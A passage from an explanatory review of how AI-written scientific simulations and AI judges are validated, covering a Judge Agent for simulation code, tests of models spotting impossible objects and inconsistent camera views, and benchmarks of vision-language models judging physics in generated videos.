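| 8 | 101.3 °C | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 100.3 °C | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each time the number of segments doubles, the change in the result shrinks to about a quarter, as theory predicts for this method. An engineer can see this without knowing the exact answer. If the changes stayed large or grew, the result would depend on the mesh and be untrustworthy.

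**Is the error bounded?** Convergence alone does not show how close the current answer is. For this rod and method, there is a formula for the largest possible error:

error ≤ h² × M / 96

M is the largest curvature of the heating term, here 987 × π² = 9,741. With 16 segments, the bound is 0.4 °C. If the engineer needs the temperature to within 1 °C, 8 segments are too few but 16 are enough.

None of these tests shows that the equations describe the real rod. If one end is actually insulated, the middle reaches 257 °C and the insulated end 314 °C, but a simulation that assumes ice at both ends still passes every test and converges to 100 °C. The building-design loop without its beam rule had a similar weakness, because its calculations could be correct while its check was incomplete.

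### A Judge Agent that applies the tests

In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, Yang (2026) automates this kind of testing for programs that a language model writes. The Judge Agent relies on mathematical validation rather than a model's opinion of the code.

The system first uses a language model to turn a request into a specification, which lists the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting state, the quantity wanted and the required accuracy. The Judge Agent then applies five checks before the simulation runs, including whether the units match, the boundary conditions are complete, the problem is well posed and the numerical method is stable. After the run, it checks whether the result respects conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits. If a check fails, the system revises its plan up to three times or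 rejects the problem.

One example is the reconstruction of a CT image, which shows how strongly each part of the body absorbs X-rays. Without the Judge Agent, the program reconstructed the image as if the scanner had turned 360°, when it had turned only 180°. The image had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values. The negative values are physically impossible because tissue cannot absorb a negative amount of X-rays.

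Yang counts a result as a silent failure if it is plausible but outside the required accuracy and the system gives no warning. The test had 134 cases.

| Checks applied | Silent failures |
|---|---|
| None | 56 (42%) |
| Only those before the run | 8 (6%) |
| Those before and after the run | 2 (1.5%) |

Yang used 12 of the 134 cases to develop the checks and wrote 50 to be difficult, so the full set is not a sample of ordinary requests. The other 72 are the best evidence. Twelve outside scientists each submitted six problems they had already solved, and an independent coordinator collected them all before the system ran any. The system solved 64 of the 72 (89%) and gave an error bound for each solution. Without the Judge Agent, it solved 53%. Of the eight problems the full system did not solve, it rejected five, ran out of memory on two and got one wrong. Three of the rejections were correct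 because the problems were ill posed.

Both remaining silent failures occurred near a point where a system can switch between different kinds of behaviour. For example, a thin column pressed from the end stays straight until the load reaches a critical value, then bows to one side. A simulation may keep the column straight beyond that load, which satisfies the equations but is not what a real column does. Yang proposes changing the load by 5% and flagging the result if the answer changes by more than half, but has not yet tested this. Two failures in 134 cases is a rate of 1.5%, which Yang treats as a lower bound. With so few failures, the true rate for similar problems could be as high as about 5%.

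The paper does not claim a better equation solver, and it notes that established packages such as COMSOL are more accurate on any single well-defined problem. It also makes no claim about the ability of language models and does not prove its theory of which problems a computer can simulate reliably. Most importantly, the error bound is valid only if the specification is correct, and a language model writes the specification. For example, if the specification puts ice at both ends of a rod that is actually insulated at one end, the system can issue an error bound that is valid for the specified rod but not for the actual one. In 20 requests designed to mislead it, the model wrote wrong equations four times. One passage reports that the Judge Agent caught all four, but another gives its success rate as 75%.

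Yang is the paper's only author and founded the company that develops the system. The outside scientists, the coordinator and the published code reduce this conflict of interest, but the paper has no comparison with a human analyst applying the same checks.

### Models that judge broken equation solvers

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can do this kind of review by reading and running the code. They collected 32 short programs that simulate heat, waves or fluids, and made a broken copy of each. The copies still run but have a reversed sign, an extra term or a missing calculation. The researchers also prepared versions without comments, with meaningless variable names, and with misleading comments copied from a program for a different equation.

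Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash first judged each program by reading it. They could then take up to six actions, such as modifying and running the program or analysing its output, before a final verdict. At its higher reasoning setting, Gemini 3.7 judged 93% of the programs correctly from reading alone, and running them added only 1.9 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 with reasoning switched off gained 9.3 points.

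Misleading comments hurt the weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 without reasoning, the most. Even after running the code, it accepted only 25% of the correct programs with these comments, so it was not simply approving whatever ran. Gemini 3.7 was robust to the comments, and running the code never led it to change a correct verdict.

The researchers also measured how often a judge gave a broken program a higher validity score than the correct version. For Gemini 2.5 with reasoning, the rate fell from 15% to 6% after the model ran the code. Without reasoning, the rate went from 12% to 13%, so the model did not make good use of the evidence it got from running the code.

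Judges sometimes reached the correct verdict without finding the error. When Gemini 2.5 with reasoning correctly rejected a program, its explanation missed every real defect in 31% of cases. In one case without reasoning, the broken program had a reversed sign and soon produced invalid numbers. The model's explanation mentioned the invalid numbers but attributed them to a different calculation, which was correct. Gemini 3.7 named at least one real defect every time it correctly rejected a program. Another language model assessed the explanations to produce these figures. A human expert checked its assessments of 20 explanations and agreed on 18 about whether the explanation had found none, some or all of the defects.

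Running the code can also lead to false confidence. Gemini 3.7 approved a wave simulation that wrongly included an extra force. The saved output matched the values Gemini expected, but its test did not cover the extra force.

These results are encouraging for recent models, but the task was fairly easy. The programs solve textbook equations, and many of the broken copies produce runaway growth or invalid numbers. A wrong boundary condition that gives 100 °C instead of 257 °C produces neither of these signs.

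In a second experiment, Berman and colleagues tested global consistency directly. They gave eight models with downloadable weights four accounts of the same system: the code, the equations, a description in words and the numerical output. In some sets they had altered one account, and the models had to decide whether all four agreed. The models reported a conflict in 63% of the sets with altered code, but also in 47% of the sets with no conflict. Their balanced accuracy on altered code was therefore 58%, where guessing gives 50%. They did better when the numbers came from the broken program, reporting a conflict in 88% of those sets.

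When the code had been altered, the models wrongly attributed the error to the numerical output in 21% of cases. Meaningless variable names in the code also made the models worse at finding errors in the equations, even though the equations were the same.

### Two panels that disagree about the set-up

Someone still has to decide what to simulate, and in *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026) an AI agent does this for 50 objects, each described in only a few words, such as "a park bench". The agent generates a shape, decides where the object is supported and what loads act on it, and chooses the materials. A program then calculates how the object bends. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, this took an average of 6.5 minutes and $1.30 per object.

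The researchers checked the calculation by solving the same cases with a conventional method on three different meshes. They compared 47 of the 50 objects, because the conventional mesh program rejected the shapes of the other three. At the default resolution, the typical difference in displacement was 4.6% to 6.6%, depending on the mesh. Halving the cell width reduced this to 2.7% to 3.0%. For ten objects, the difference still exceeded 10% on at least one mesh, mostly because of thin walls, narrow gaps or small supports. The calculation is therefore reasonably accurate for a typical object, but less accurate for delicate shapes.

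The comparison used the same supports and loads for both methods, so it could not show whether those supports and loads were realistic. For a toothbrush, the agent held the grip still and pressed on the brush head, which is sensible. If it had held the brush head and pressed on the grip, the calculation could have converged just as well.

Luo, Conte and colleagues assessed these choices with two panels of language models, one of three Claude Fable 5.1 agents and the other of three GPT-6 Astra agents. Each panel graded the shape, the supports and loads, and the materials. Cohen's kappa between the panels was only 0.19 to 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These models were among the strongest available, so old or weak judges cannot explain the low agreement.

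To see what such a kappa means, suppose that each panel simply passes or fails every object and passes half of them. Chance agreement is then 50%, and a kappa of 0.25 corresponds to agreement on

0.50 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.50) = 62.5% of the objects.

The panels would disagree on about 19 of the 50 objects. If each object has one correct verdict, one panel must be wrong in each disagreement, so they make at least that many mistakes between them. One panel could have made all of these mistakes, or both could be unreliable. They could also both be wrong on objects where they agree.

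Low agreement therefore shows that at least one panel is unreliable, but not which one. No human engineer graded the simulations, and the researchers present the grades as only a first indication of the agent's judgment. The criteria may have been too vague, since the researchers say a proper study would first have to define what makes such a simulation sound. However, both panels gave low grades to the materials in 12 cases across the sessions with Opus 5.5 and two cheaper Claude models, and 10 of these cases involved objects with soft parts.

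## Two views that cannot show the same scene

Engineers need a simulator to judge a temperature controller, but geometry alone can show that some objects cannot exist. For example, the Penrose triangle is a drawing of three square bars that meet at their ends, each at a right angle to the next. A carpenter could build the part that remains visible when any one corner is covered, but not the whole figure. The Swedish artist Oscar Reutersvärd drew the first version in 1934, and Lionel and Roger Penrose made it famous in the 1950s.

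To see why nobody can build the whole triangle, follow the bars round from one corner. Each bar is at a right angle to the other two, so the route might go a metres to the right, b metres up and c metres back. It ends at a distance of

√(a² + b² + c²)

from the start, which is zero only if the bars have no length. With bars 1 m long, the last one ends 1.73 m from where the first began. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, describe the figure as locally consistent but geometrically impossible as a whole, much like the bookshelf specification.

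The drawing works because a picture leaves out depth. An artist can build the three bars with the gap and photograph them from the one angle at which the loose ends line up. A photograph from any other angle shows the gap, so a judge that compares the two views can find a fault that can't be seen in one of them.

### Recognising a famous figure

In *IllusionVQA* (2024), Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could recognise impossible objects. Of their 435 multiple-choice questions about illusions, 134 were about such objects. GPT-4V, the best model in the main test, answered 55% of these correctly, or 59% after seeing four solved examples, while people answered 98.5% correctly.

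In a second test, the model saw two line drawings side by side and had to say which of them, if any, showed an impossible object. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. GPT-4V was correct 49.7% of the time at best, and people made no mistakes on a sample of 200. GPT-4V could tell left from right, because it always answered correctly when shown two sports cars and asked which one was a given brand.

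These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the choice of illusions put GPT-4V at a disadvantage even then. The researchers had removed every illusion it could already describe accurately, because the picture might have been in its training data. A year later, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 71.49% on the multiple-choice questions, possibly because it had memorised common illusions.

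A model that has seen many Penrose triangles captioned "impossible" can give the right answer without tracing how the bars connect. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested for this with ordinary pictures that resemble famous illusions. One showed a normal elephant in place of the well-known drawing of an elephant with an unclear number of legs. The three leading models of the time treated most of the ordinary pictures as illusions too.

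Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, measured the effect on newer models. In one of their 27 illusions, two equal circles appear to differ in size because of the circles around them. The researchers also made versions in which the two circles actually differ in size. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both a question, such as "Are the circles the same size?", and its opposite.

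GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. Some of the altered differences were hard to see, but that explains only part of the drop, because GPT-5 scored 52.2% on the altered pictures when the misleading surroundings were removed. When told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, it scored 64 points higher on altered size illusions but 84 points lower on the originals, so it seems to have mostly switched from one default answer to the other.

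These illusions involve length, colour and angle, so the percentages may not apply to impossible objects, but they do show why a test needs unfamiliar pictures. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used 650 confusing photographs of real scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2%. Because the scenes are real, the test doesn't show whether a model can recognise an impossible one.

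### An object from a third camera position

Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, found a way to make unfamiliar impossible scenes in large numbers. They started with realistic computer-generated rooms, each shown from several camera positions, and took three views of the same room. Suppose all three show a chair. The procedure is:

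1. Keep the first view as it is.
2. Erase the chair from the second view and have a program fill in the background.
3. Cut the chair out of the third view and paste it into the empty place in the second, at about the original size.

The second camera is 30° further round the room than the first, and the third is 60° further round than the first. In the second view, everything has turned by 30° except the chair, which has turned by 60°, as it should only in the third view. The first and second views may both look normal, but they cannot show the same motionless room. To find the fault, a viewer has to work out from the rest of the room how the camera moved, then check whether each object fits that movement.

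The researchers generated over 10,000 pairs, inspected them by hand and kept 615. The first picture in each pair has up to 26 objects labeled with letters, and the task is to name the object that does not fit. Guessing would be right 7.9% of the time.

People were right 84.8% of the time. The best model, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning effort, was right 34.2% of the time. More effort did not help. GPT-5 scored 31.4% at the medium setting and 30.2% at the highest, though these drops are small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 29% at every setting.

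The models were also much less consistent than people. GPT-5 found 45% of the faults in distant objects but only 27% of those in close ones, while people found about 84% and 83%. GPT-5 judged 61% of the pictures on walls correctly and 15% of the sofas. Some pasted objects are visibly tilted, which makes the fault easier to notice. When the object was roughly upright, people still found 80% of the faults and GPT-5 found 30%.

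### Traces of the editing

A pasted chair can have a slightly wrong edge or a smudged background, and a viewer could spot these without understanding the room. The researchers therefore tried two other versions of each pair. In one, they cut out the object and pasted the same image back, which leaves editing traces but no geometric fault. In the other, they changed nothing. The model still had to name an object, and the table shows how often it named the one altered in the main test.

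| Model | Object from the third view | Same object pasted back | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (low effort) | 34.2% | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (medium effort) | 29.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.6% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 24.7% | 19.5% | 20.7% |

The second and third columns are nearly the same, so editing traces alone did not reveal the object. But all the models beat 7.9% even when nothing was wrong, probably because the procedure selects fairly large, noticeable objects, which the models also tend to name. The last column is therefore a better baseline than random guessing. Compared with that baseline, the geometric fault raised GPT-5's score by about 20 points and Qwen3-VL 8B's by less than 6, although their headline scores are much closer.

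The published controls cover only models, so people may have noticed some of the pasted edges. If they did, 84.8% overstates how well they judge the geometry. The gap between people and GPT-5 is probably too large for this to explain entirely.

Khangaonkar and colleagues also trained the smallest Qwen model on pairs of this kind, and its score rose from 24.7% to 69.2% in rooms it had not seen. The pictures evidently contain enough information for a small model to do far better than GPT-5. However, similar training improved the small model's results on three other tests of three-dimensional perception by only about two points each, so it may have learned to spot traces of pasting as well as geometry.

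### When a difference is not a contradiction

In the pasted-object test, the model is told that something is wrong. A judge gets no such warning, and most differences between two views of a room are harmless. For example, a lamp may be missing from one picture because a cupboard hides it or because it is outside the frame.

*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if two photographed views of a real place are consistent. The researchers had an image generator add an object, such as a fire extinguisher, to one view in each pair. In half of the 300 pairs, the area around the object is visible in both views but the object appears in only one, so the views contradict each other. In the other half, the object is in an area visible in only one view, so the views are compatible.

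Both halves contain a visible change, so a model can't succeed just by noticing one. The table shows how three simple strategies would score.

| Strategy | Object both views should show | Object only one view can show | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say the views agree | Wrong | Right | 50% |
| Report every added object | Right | Wrong | 50% |
| Work out what each camera can see | Right | Right | 100% |

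All twelve models scored between 47.0% and 55.7%. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is nearly 6 points, so even the best result could easily be luck. Two models, Phi-4-multimodal and LLaVA-OneVision-2, answered that the views agreed every time, so as judges they would approve every pair. LLaVA-OneVision-2 gave the same answers when it received no pictures.

The same models did much better when they were given two views and asked which of two objects was closer to a third. GPT-5.5 was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 54.3% on consistency. General knowledge may explain part of the difference, since a pillow is probably nearer to a bed than to a sink, and one Qwen model scored 63.7% on distances without any pictures. But GPT-5.5 scored well above that, so a model can judge distances well and still fail to notice when two views conflict.

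A counting task gives a clearer idea of what goes wrong. If one view shows three chairs, the other shows four, and two of these are the same chairs, the room has

3 + 4 − 2 = 5 chairs.

Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly in 81.5% of cases when both views showed the same objects, but in only 50.0% when each view showed some objects that the other did not. In the four models the researchers examined more closely, the answer often equalled the larger of the two views' counts, which would be four here. Those models had apparently not identified which chairs appeared in both views. *SSMNBench* (2026) reports that 17 models similarly failed to combine partial evidence from several cameras and did worse when given extra views they did not need.

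The prompt's wording weakens the consistency result, though. The prompt lists an "extra object" as an example of a clear inconsistency and does not mention that an object may be visible to only one camera. A careful person following those instructions could reject the harmless fire extinguisher. Suhas and colleagues report no human score, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the wording.

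The faults in both tests also take up a small part of the picture. The pasted objects fill 5% to 10% of it, and a model that reads a reduced copy of the image may lose details that show which way a chair faces. Some of the scores may also be out of date already. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and although the fire-extinguisher test includes the more recent GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, neither test includes a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

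### The same pictures in front of a judge

The questions in both tests are directly about the fault, so the tests measure a perceptual skill that judging requires, not judging itself. A judge that looks at several renders of a CAD part needs the same skill, but its prompt may not mention whether the views agree.

Khangaonkar and colleagues tried one ordinary judging method on their pairs. GPT-5 wrote a caption for the first view. GPT-4o then saw either the original pair or the altered one, presented as frames from a video, and had to say whether the video matched the caption. The score was the probability it gave to "yes". GPT-4o scored the original pair higher in 50.1% of cases, which is no better than chance.

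This is partly due to the question, because both pairs match the caption. GPT-4o might have done better if prompted about geometry, but probably not by much, since it found the faulty object only 19.0% of the time when asked directly. The researchers chose this method because people use it to compare generated images and expect the more realistic one to score higher. Some developers also use such scores to steer image generators, which would not prevent these faults.

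### Checking the views with a program

A program can test whether two views fit together by using the positions of the cameras. Take the simplest case, in which the second camera is b metres to the right of the first and points in the same direction. A point in the room is X metres to the right of the first camera, Y metres above it and Z metres in front of it. Its position in each picture, measured from the centre, is

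first view: x₁ = fX / Z, y₁ = fY / Z

second view: x₂ = f(X − b) / Z, y₂ = fY / Z

where f is a constant of the camera, in pixels. This gives two rules for any point that has not moved:

- Its height in the picture stays the same: y₁ = y₂.
- It shifts to the left by an amount that depends on its distance: x₁ − x₂ = fb / Z.

Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.5 m apart. The front of a chair seat 2 m away should shift by 1,000 × 0.5 / 2 = 250 pixels. If the program finds the same corner of the seat 40 pixels lower in the second picture, the chair has moved or does not belong there. When the second camera also turns or moves forwards, the first rule takes a more general form, in which the match for each point in one picture must lie on a particular line in the other, called the point's epipolar line.

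The first rule can miss a pasted object. Suppose the back of the seat is 2.5 m away, so it should shift by 200 pixels. A third camera, 1 m to the right of the first, would see shifts of 500 pixels for the front and 400 for the back. If an editor pastes this image of the chair into the second view with the front edge in the right place, the shifts become 250 and 150. Every point is still at the correct height. But by the second rule, the back of the seat is now

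Z = 1,000 × 0.5 / 150 = 3.33 m

away, which makes the seat 1.33 m deep instead of 0.5 m. To reject it, the program has to know roughly how deep a seat is, or that there is a wall 3 m away, just as the solver needed the size of the washers.

If a fire extinguisher appears in only one view, the program needs to calculate where it should appear in the other. If that position is inside the frame and nothing nearer blocks it, the extinguisher should be visible, so its absence is a contradiction. To check this, the program needs the distance to the extinguisher and to anything that might hide it. Computer-generated rooms come with these distances, but for photographs the program has to estimate them.

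The camera positions are often unknown too, so the program has to work them out from the pictures. Suhas and colleagues used two standard tools to find the areas the two views share. The first, SIFT, finds small distinctive patches, such as the corner of a poster, and matches them between the pictures. Some matches are wrong, so the second tool, RANSAC, looks for a large group of matches that fit a single camera movement. It picks a few at random, calculates the movement they imply and counts how many of the others fit it. It repeats this many times and keeps the movement that fits the most matches.

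One common version uses eight matches at a time. If 70% of all matches are correct, a random set of eight has only a 0.7⁸ = 5.8% chance of being all correct. But after 100 attempts, the chance of finding at least one such set is 1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

RANSAC normally discards the matches that do not fit, but a consistency check should examine them. Rejected matches scattered across the picture are probably matching errors. If most of them are on one chair while the rest of the room fits, the chair is probably inconsistent between the two views. Turning a chair between two real photographs would produce the same pattern, so the check also assumes that nothing moved.

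The method works badly on blank walls, which have no distinctive patches, and on mirrors, whose reflections shift differently from the surface of the glass. In a row of identical chairs, the program may match the wrong ones. Suhas and colleagues discarded pairs in which it could not reliably identify the shared area and checked the rest by hand. Generated pictures can be harder still, because if many objects are in the wrong place, there may be no single camera movement that fits most of the scene.

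## Generated videos that break physical laws

A chair pasted into a still image from another camera position is inconsistent with the rest of the view. Objects in a video can move between frames, and the fault is often a movement that no real object could make, even though each frame may look like a perfect photograph.

### What single frames leave out

Suppose a generated video shows a ball that falls 19.6 cm in 0.2 seconds. The table gives two ways it could do so.

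| Time | Ball released from rest | Ball drifting down at a steady speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.1 s | 4.9 cm | 9.8 cm |
| 0.2 s | 19.6 cm | 19.6 cm |

The first and last frames are identical in both versions. A judge needs at least three positions, y₁, y₂ and y₃, at equal intervals Δt to work out the acceleration:

acceleration = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / Δt²

For the released ball this gives (19.6 − 9.8 + 0) / 0.01 = 980 cm/s², which is normal gravity. For the drifting ball it gives zero.

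Other faults also appear only over time. A cup can vanish and come back, or a ping-pong ball can send a bowling ball across the room, as if the ping-pong ball had become far heavier during the clip.

Many judges receive only a few frames of a video. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on generated robot videos about five seconds long. Nine models received eight evenly spaced frames, or one every 0.71 seconds, and the tenth received four. A ball dropped from a 75 cm table lands in 0.39 seconds, so its whole fall can happen between two of the eight frames. If a cup vanishes for 0.3 seconds at a random moment, the chance that a frame shows it missing is about 0.3 / 0.71 = 42% with eight frames and 18% with four. If no frame does, the judge may have no evidence of the fault, however it is prompted.

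A developer can choose frames to suit the question. *PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with the moment when the evidence should appear in a 120-frame clip, and a program finds the corresponding moment in the generated video. For example, frame 60 becomes frame 40 in an 81-frame video. This works only if the generated event happens at the expected time, and Meng and colleagues warn that the chosen frames can still miss a brief contact or splash.

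A judge can fail to track motion even when it sees enough frames. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that many models encode each frame separately, so the language model may get a good description of every frame but no record of which part moved where.

### What people notice and models miss

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, compared ten models with 16 untrained viewers. Five video generators received the first frame and a description of real videos, and the researchers selected generated clips with a clear physical fault. The viewers and the models then judged whether each clip in an even mix of real and faulty ones looked physically realistic. The measure is

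J = share of real clips called realistic − share of faulty clips called realistic

A judge that guesses has a J of 0, and a perfect one has a J of 100%. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J) / 2. The ranges for people cover the five generators.

| | J, third-person clips | Balanced accuracy | J, first-person clips | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers | 25–37% | 62–69% | 48–62% | 74–81% |
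| Best result of any model | 19% | 60% | 10% | 55% |

The models' main mistake was accepting faulty clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74% of the faults in third-person clips and 90% in first-person clips. Zhang and colleagues tried different frame sampling and extended reasoning, but neither helped much.

The viewers missed many faults too, partly because they were told to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear problem. Ninety experts with science or engineering degrees examined the generated videos more carefully, using slow-motion playback. Two experts marked each video independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The experts found at least one fault in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person ones.

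At that rate, if Gemini accepted every physically sound third-person video and 74% of the faulty ones, about 79% of the videos it approved would be faulty.

Models can also flag the wrong problem. In one video, a piece of ice sprays water for no reason and grows as it melts. The experts noted both faults, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a problem with a shadow that did not exist.

### A test without clues in the wording

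A multiple-choice test can overstate a judge's ability if the answer options give away the correct one. Motamed and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions from an earlier benchmark, Impossible Videos, without showing it the videos. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Each question had one plausible option and four implausible ones, so the wording suggested that something impossible had happened.

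The researchers' own benchmark, ImplausiBench, pairs 150 real videos with 150 generated ones. Each generated video starts from the same frame as its real counterpart but contains a clear physical fault. Both videos in a pair share one question with seven answers: three describe possible events, three describe impossible ones, and the last is "None of the above". The researchers rewrote the answers whenever a language model could exploit the wording. GPT-4o's accuracy without the video fell to about 22%, slightly above the 14.3% expected by chance.

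In the main test, the models answered an open question about whether the events looked real or implausible, and why. People watched each video and decided whether the model's answer described it correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Impossible videos | Real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, original | 3.3 | 98.7 |
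| LLaVA-NeXT, ordinary extra training | 34.0 | 45.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, TRAVL | 52.7 | 47.3 |

People graded the answers but didn't take the test themselves, so the results don't show how well a person would do on it. GPT-4o also graded the answers, more strictly. Under its grading, Gemini scored 29.3% on impossible videos and the TRAVL model scored 28.7%.

TRAVL is a training recipe that gives a model information about motion. A tracking program follows small patches of the picture from frame to frame. New layers in the model relate each patch to the others in its frame. Across frames, they relate it only to patches on the same track. The researchers trained these layers, and the part that passes their output to the language model, on 3,482 videos.

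The training made the model much better at detecting impossible events, but the model also began to reject real videos. When it only had to label each video plausible or implausible, the original model accepted 98.7% of real videos and rejected 10.0% of impossible ones, a balanced accuracy of 54%. Ordinary training on the same videos raised this to 64%, and TRAVL raised it to 71%, so more than half of the gain came from the training videos rather than from tracking.

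Some of the gain may come from recognising the look of generated video rather than from understanding physics. In both the training data and the test, every plausible video is real and every implausible one is generated. This shortcut is less useful when the model must also give a correct explanation, but the plausible-or-implausible test doesn't require one.

### A question about particular errors

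Milkey and colleagues used the same judges but changed the question. Their benchmark has 439 videos from four generators, and a person rated the visible physics of each from 1 to 4. For 320 "observable" videos, the generator's prompt matched the first frame. For the other 119, called "unobservable", the prompt added a property the frame could not show, such as tea as thick as molasses.

The standard question was how physically plausible the video was. The targeted question included instructions to count only physics errors, such as objects passing through each other, vanishing, floating or moving without being touched, and to ignore whether the robot succeeded and how much moved. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

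| Judge | Standard, observable | Standard, unobservable | Targeted, observable | Targeted, unobservable | Targeted plus signals, observable | Targeted plus signals, unobservable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
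| Average of all ten | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Many of the judges were near chance with the standard question, and the targeted question improved eight of the ten. The targeted question added both a list of errors and an instruction to ignore success and movement, and the instruction may explain part of the improvement. One generator, MAGI, often left the robot almost motionless, and people rated its videos the most plausible on average because nothing impossible happened. A judge that treated a failed task as a physical fault would rank these videos too low.

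The targeted question also helped on VideoPhy-2, a video collection not limited to robots. Qwen3-VL-32B's AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.720, a smaller gain than the 0.20 on observable robot videos. Two other Qwen models also improved.

A program computes the signals in the last two columns from the video. For example, it tracks distinctive points and counts how many disappear without reaching the edge of the picture, which may mean an object has vanished. With the standard question, adding these signals raised the average AUC for all videos from 0.53 to 0.61. With the targeted question, they helped the weaker judges, particularly on unobservable videos, but added nothing for Qwen3-VL-32B. The signals alone reached an AUC of 0.60 on observable videos and 0.65 on unobservable ones.

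Combining all ten judges with the signals gave an AUC of 0.72 over all videos and 0.71 on the unobservable ones. Scoring each unobservable video by its generator's average human rating did just as well, with an AUC of 0.72, so part of the system's success may come from telling good generators from bad ones. When the system compared unobservable videos from the same generator, its AUC was 0.67.

A plausible video can also show the wrong physics for its prompt. People rated 47 of the unobservable videos as plausible, but 34 of these did not show the stated property. In one, the molasses-like tea pours like water, which is realistic for ordinary tea. This resembles the mathematics solutions that were coherent but did not fit their questions. (Some of the 34 videos, particularly MAGI's, may simply contain too little action to reveal the property.)

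The judges were poor at detecting this mismatch, with an average AUC of 0.57, even when the prompt stated the property and the expected result. Adding the signals raised the AUC to 0.70, but predicting from the generator's identity alone gave 0.68, so the improvement is weak evidence that the system could recognise thick tea.

### Questions written for one scene

Meng and colleagues ask even more specific questions. *PhyMetric* has 1,115 scenes with eight yes-or-no questions each. For a knife cutting a tomato, the judge must say whether the blade touches the tomato and whether the tomato then separates. The judge also receives a written expectation covering the physical law, the likely sequence of events, the visible signs and common errors. A language model writes this expectation from the scene's description, without access to the generated video.

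In one scene, an apple was supposed to fall from a branch, and the judge was asked whether its downward speed increased between the early and middle frames. The judge answered no because the apple was still hovering near the branch. A general verdict of "implausible" would not have identified that fault.

Meng and colleagues tested whether specific questions help by replacing all eight with one general question about whether the video shows the correct physical behaviour. Without the written expectation, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 49.3% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 72.8% to 48.1%. They conclude that scene-specific questions are necessary for meaningful evaluation.

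These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In every scene, the answer is yes to four questions and no to the other four, so a judge that gives the same answer to the general question all eight times will match exactly four of them, however well it understands the video. The reference answers also describe what a correct video would show rather than what the generated one shows, so a judge could score 100% by reading the scene's description and ignoring the video.

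Correlation with human answers is a better test, and it did not improve consistently. Specific questions raised it from 0.121 to 0.216 for GPT-5.4 but lowered it from 0.192 to 0.165 for Qwen3.5-9B. The comparison covers only 100 scenes, so each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2.

The written expectation might help only because the judging model wrote it itself. To check this, the researchers had four language models, not including GPT-5.4, write expectations for the same scenes. GPT-5.4's correlation with people rose from 0.216 without an expectation to between 0.250 and 0.293 with one. Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 0.165 to 0.201 with its own text and to between 0.209 and 0.251 with text from the others. Both models therefore improved with expectations written by other models, though the gains are small compared with the margin of error.

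The result for the third judge, Qwen2.5-VL, is unclear because the paper gives two values for its correlation without an expectation, 0.215 and 0.015. With an expectation, the correlation was between 0.104 and 0.194, which is an improvement only if 0.015 is the correct value.

### Marks out of five and pairs of videos

A judge can also be asked to compare two videos instead of marking one. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods, with 200 videos to mark from 1 to 5 and 100 pairs to compare. The table gives the rank correlation between the judge's marks and the reference marks, and the percentage of comparisons the judge got right.

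| Model | Correlation of marks | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.57 | 57 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.35 | 59 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.02 | 50 |

Some models gave almost every video the same mark. Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi K2.5 mostly gave the highest mark, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 tended to give the lowest. A model that always gives 5 is right about every real video, because Peng and colleagues assigned 5 to all of them.

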